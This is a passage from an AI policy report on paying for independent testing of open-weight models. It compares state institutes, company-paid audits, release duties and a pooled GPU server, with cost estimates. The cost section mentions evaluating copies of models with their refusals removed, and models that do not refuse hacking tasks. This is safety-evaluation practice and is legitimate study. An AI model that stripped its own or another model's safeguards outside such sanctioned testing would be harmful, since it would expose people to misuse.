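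A subsidy can also pay for tests that would have happened anyway. The best way to measure this would be to compare applicants who narrowly won an allocation with those who narrowly missed one, and count the evaluations each group published over the next year. NAIRR already reviews and ranks proposals, so it could do this at little cost.

### Can subsidized evaluators stay independent?

Public computing removes the most obvious conflict of interest, because the evaluator no longer depends on the company whose model it is testing. However, the Senate bill lets private organizations contribute resources to NAIRR, and the CalCompute statute allows private donations if the University of California hosts the cluster. A donor could therefore have the same stake in a result as a company that gives evaluators credits directly.

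Governments have their own interests. A US agency might welcome a finding that a Chinese model is dangerous more than the same finding about an American one. The Senate bill requires an annual public report but does not protect an evaluator's right to publish.

Adan and colleagues argue that access to compute without control over it can deepen dependence, and they recommend that support be renewable and last several years. A one-year allocation on a public machine has the same weakness as a company's credits if recipients don't know whether it will be renewed.

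The fourth premise is still easier to satisfy than the second or third. A program can keep suppliers off the committee that chooses projects, promise support for several years, and give up any right to review results before publication. These rules would add little to a program's cost, but no current proposal includes all of them.

### Other ways to get models tested

Governments could also pay for testing directly, or make developers pay for it.

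| Approach | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Does it reach Chinese open-weight models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State institutes | Taxpayers | The institute | Yes, once the weights are public |
| Company-paid audits | The developer | The auditor, within an agreed scope | Only if the developer agrees or a law applies to it |
| Duties on release | The developer | Regulators or standards bodies | Only where regulators can enforce them |
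| Pooled servers | Governments, foundations or members | Each evaluator | Yes, once the weights are public |

State institutes already have staff, servers and private tests. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill to write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, on the same day it approved the CREATE AI Act. The CAISI bill would make the institute's future more secure. But few outsiders have the hardware to check an institute's work on the largest models for mistakes, or to continue that work if the government tells the institute to stop studying a subject. State institutes therefore work best alongside independent evaluators.

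Company-paid audits are spreading, mainly among US companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Some of these companies have released open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. The deadline doesn't cover Z.ai, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which make the leading Chinese models, or Amazon, which makes Ergo.

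The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, has a similar focus. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would require audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, largely ending its chances in that form. The audits could tell the public a lot about these companies, but they wouldn't fill the gap in testing models that other developers have already released.

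Özcan and colleagues propose a duty on developers to assess a model's risks before anyone can download it, and to release only as much as the evidence supports. Most models could stay fully open. For a dangerous one, only approved researchers might get the weights, or outsiders might test it in a sandbox on the developer's machines. Özcan and colleagues expect developers to help pay for this.

Before release, a developer can still fix or withhold a model. But there is no common standard for when a release is too risky. In 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as a possible biological and chemical weapons risk, while DeepSeek openly released an R1 update that outscored it on general benchmarks. A duty in one country could also push developers to release elsewhere. And if developers decide who counts as an approved researcher, outsiders lose the freedom that open weights gave them.

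### A year of one pooled server

A pooled server would host each new open-weight model for many evaluators. The National Research Platform, whose members contribute their own hardware to a shared system, is a partial precedent. CENIC, a California research network, reports that the platform has 82 member institutions and 1,465 GPUs. Pacific Wave's *Reimagining Supercomputing with the Distributed Bring-Your-Own-Resources Model* adds that members can try equipment before buying it and learn from one another.

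The average is about 18 GPUs per institution, and GPUs at different sites can't easily run one huge model together. An evaluation pool would need at least one large server in one place. Eight B300s can hold either GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. At Sarı's November median price, and with assumed figures for staff and other costs, a year would cost:

```
8 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $9.32          ≈ $653,000
2 engineers × $200,000                = $400,000
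sandboxes, storage and judge models   ≈  $50,000
total                                 ≈ $1.1 million
```

Suppose the server does useful work 60% of the time, or 5,256 hours a year, and the rest goes to loading models, repairs and idle time. One evaluation here means the 41-task agent test, run eight times on the original model and eight times on a copy with its refusals removed. It produces about 197 million output tokens, which takes 91 hours at 600 tokens per second. The server could therefore complete 57 evaluations a year.

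The server can process more requests together if several groups use the same model at once. At an assumed overall speed of 1,500 tokens per second, it could run 144 evaluations. Buying the server would also lower the cost, from $653,000 a year to about $241,000. The lower figure spreads Hashrate Index's median asking price of $544,280 over three years and adds an assumed $60,000 a year for power, hosting and repairs.

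| | One group at a time | Several groups at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluations per year | 57 | 144 |
| Cost per evaluation, rented server | $19,400 | $7,700 |
| Cost per evaluation, bought server | $12,100 | $4,800 |

These costs are high compared with an API's, even if the pool is busy and owns its server. Sixteen runs of the agent test through an API would cost about $3,400 at GLM-5.2's launch prices. Evaluators should therefore keep the pool for work that APIs don't allow.

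A fairer comparison is with a group that rents its own server. The group would pay about $5,000 for GPU time and, if setup took an engineer two weeks, another $7,700 for labor. The total of about $12,700 is slightly more than the pool would cost if it bought its server and served one group at a time. The pool becomes much cheaper only when several groups share a model, because its engineers then do the setup once for everyone.

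Low demand would erase the savings. If the rented server did useful work only 20% of the time, it would complete 19 evaluations at about $58,000 each. A sensible pilot program would rent the server for a few weeks after each major release and wait to buy one until enough groups had signed up. It would also need to isolate users from one another, because some would be running models that don't refuse hacking tasks.

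If the server is bought, the two engineers account for 58% of the budget, so a funder that donated only the GPUs would leave most of the cost uncovered.
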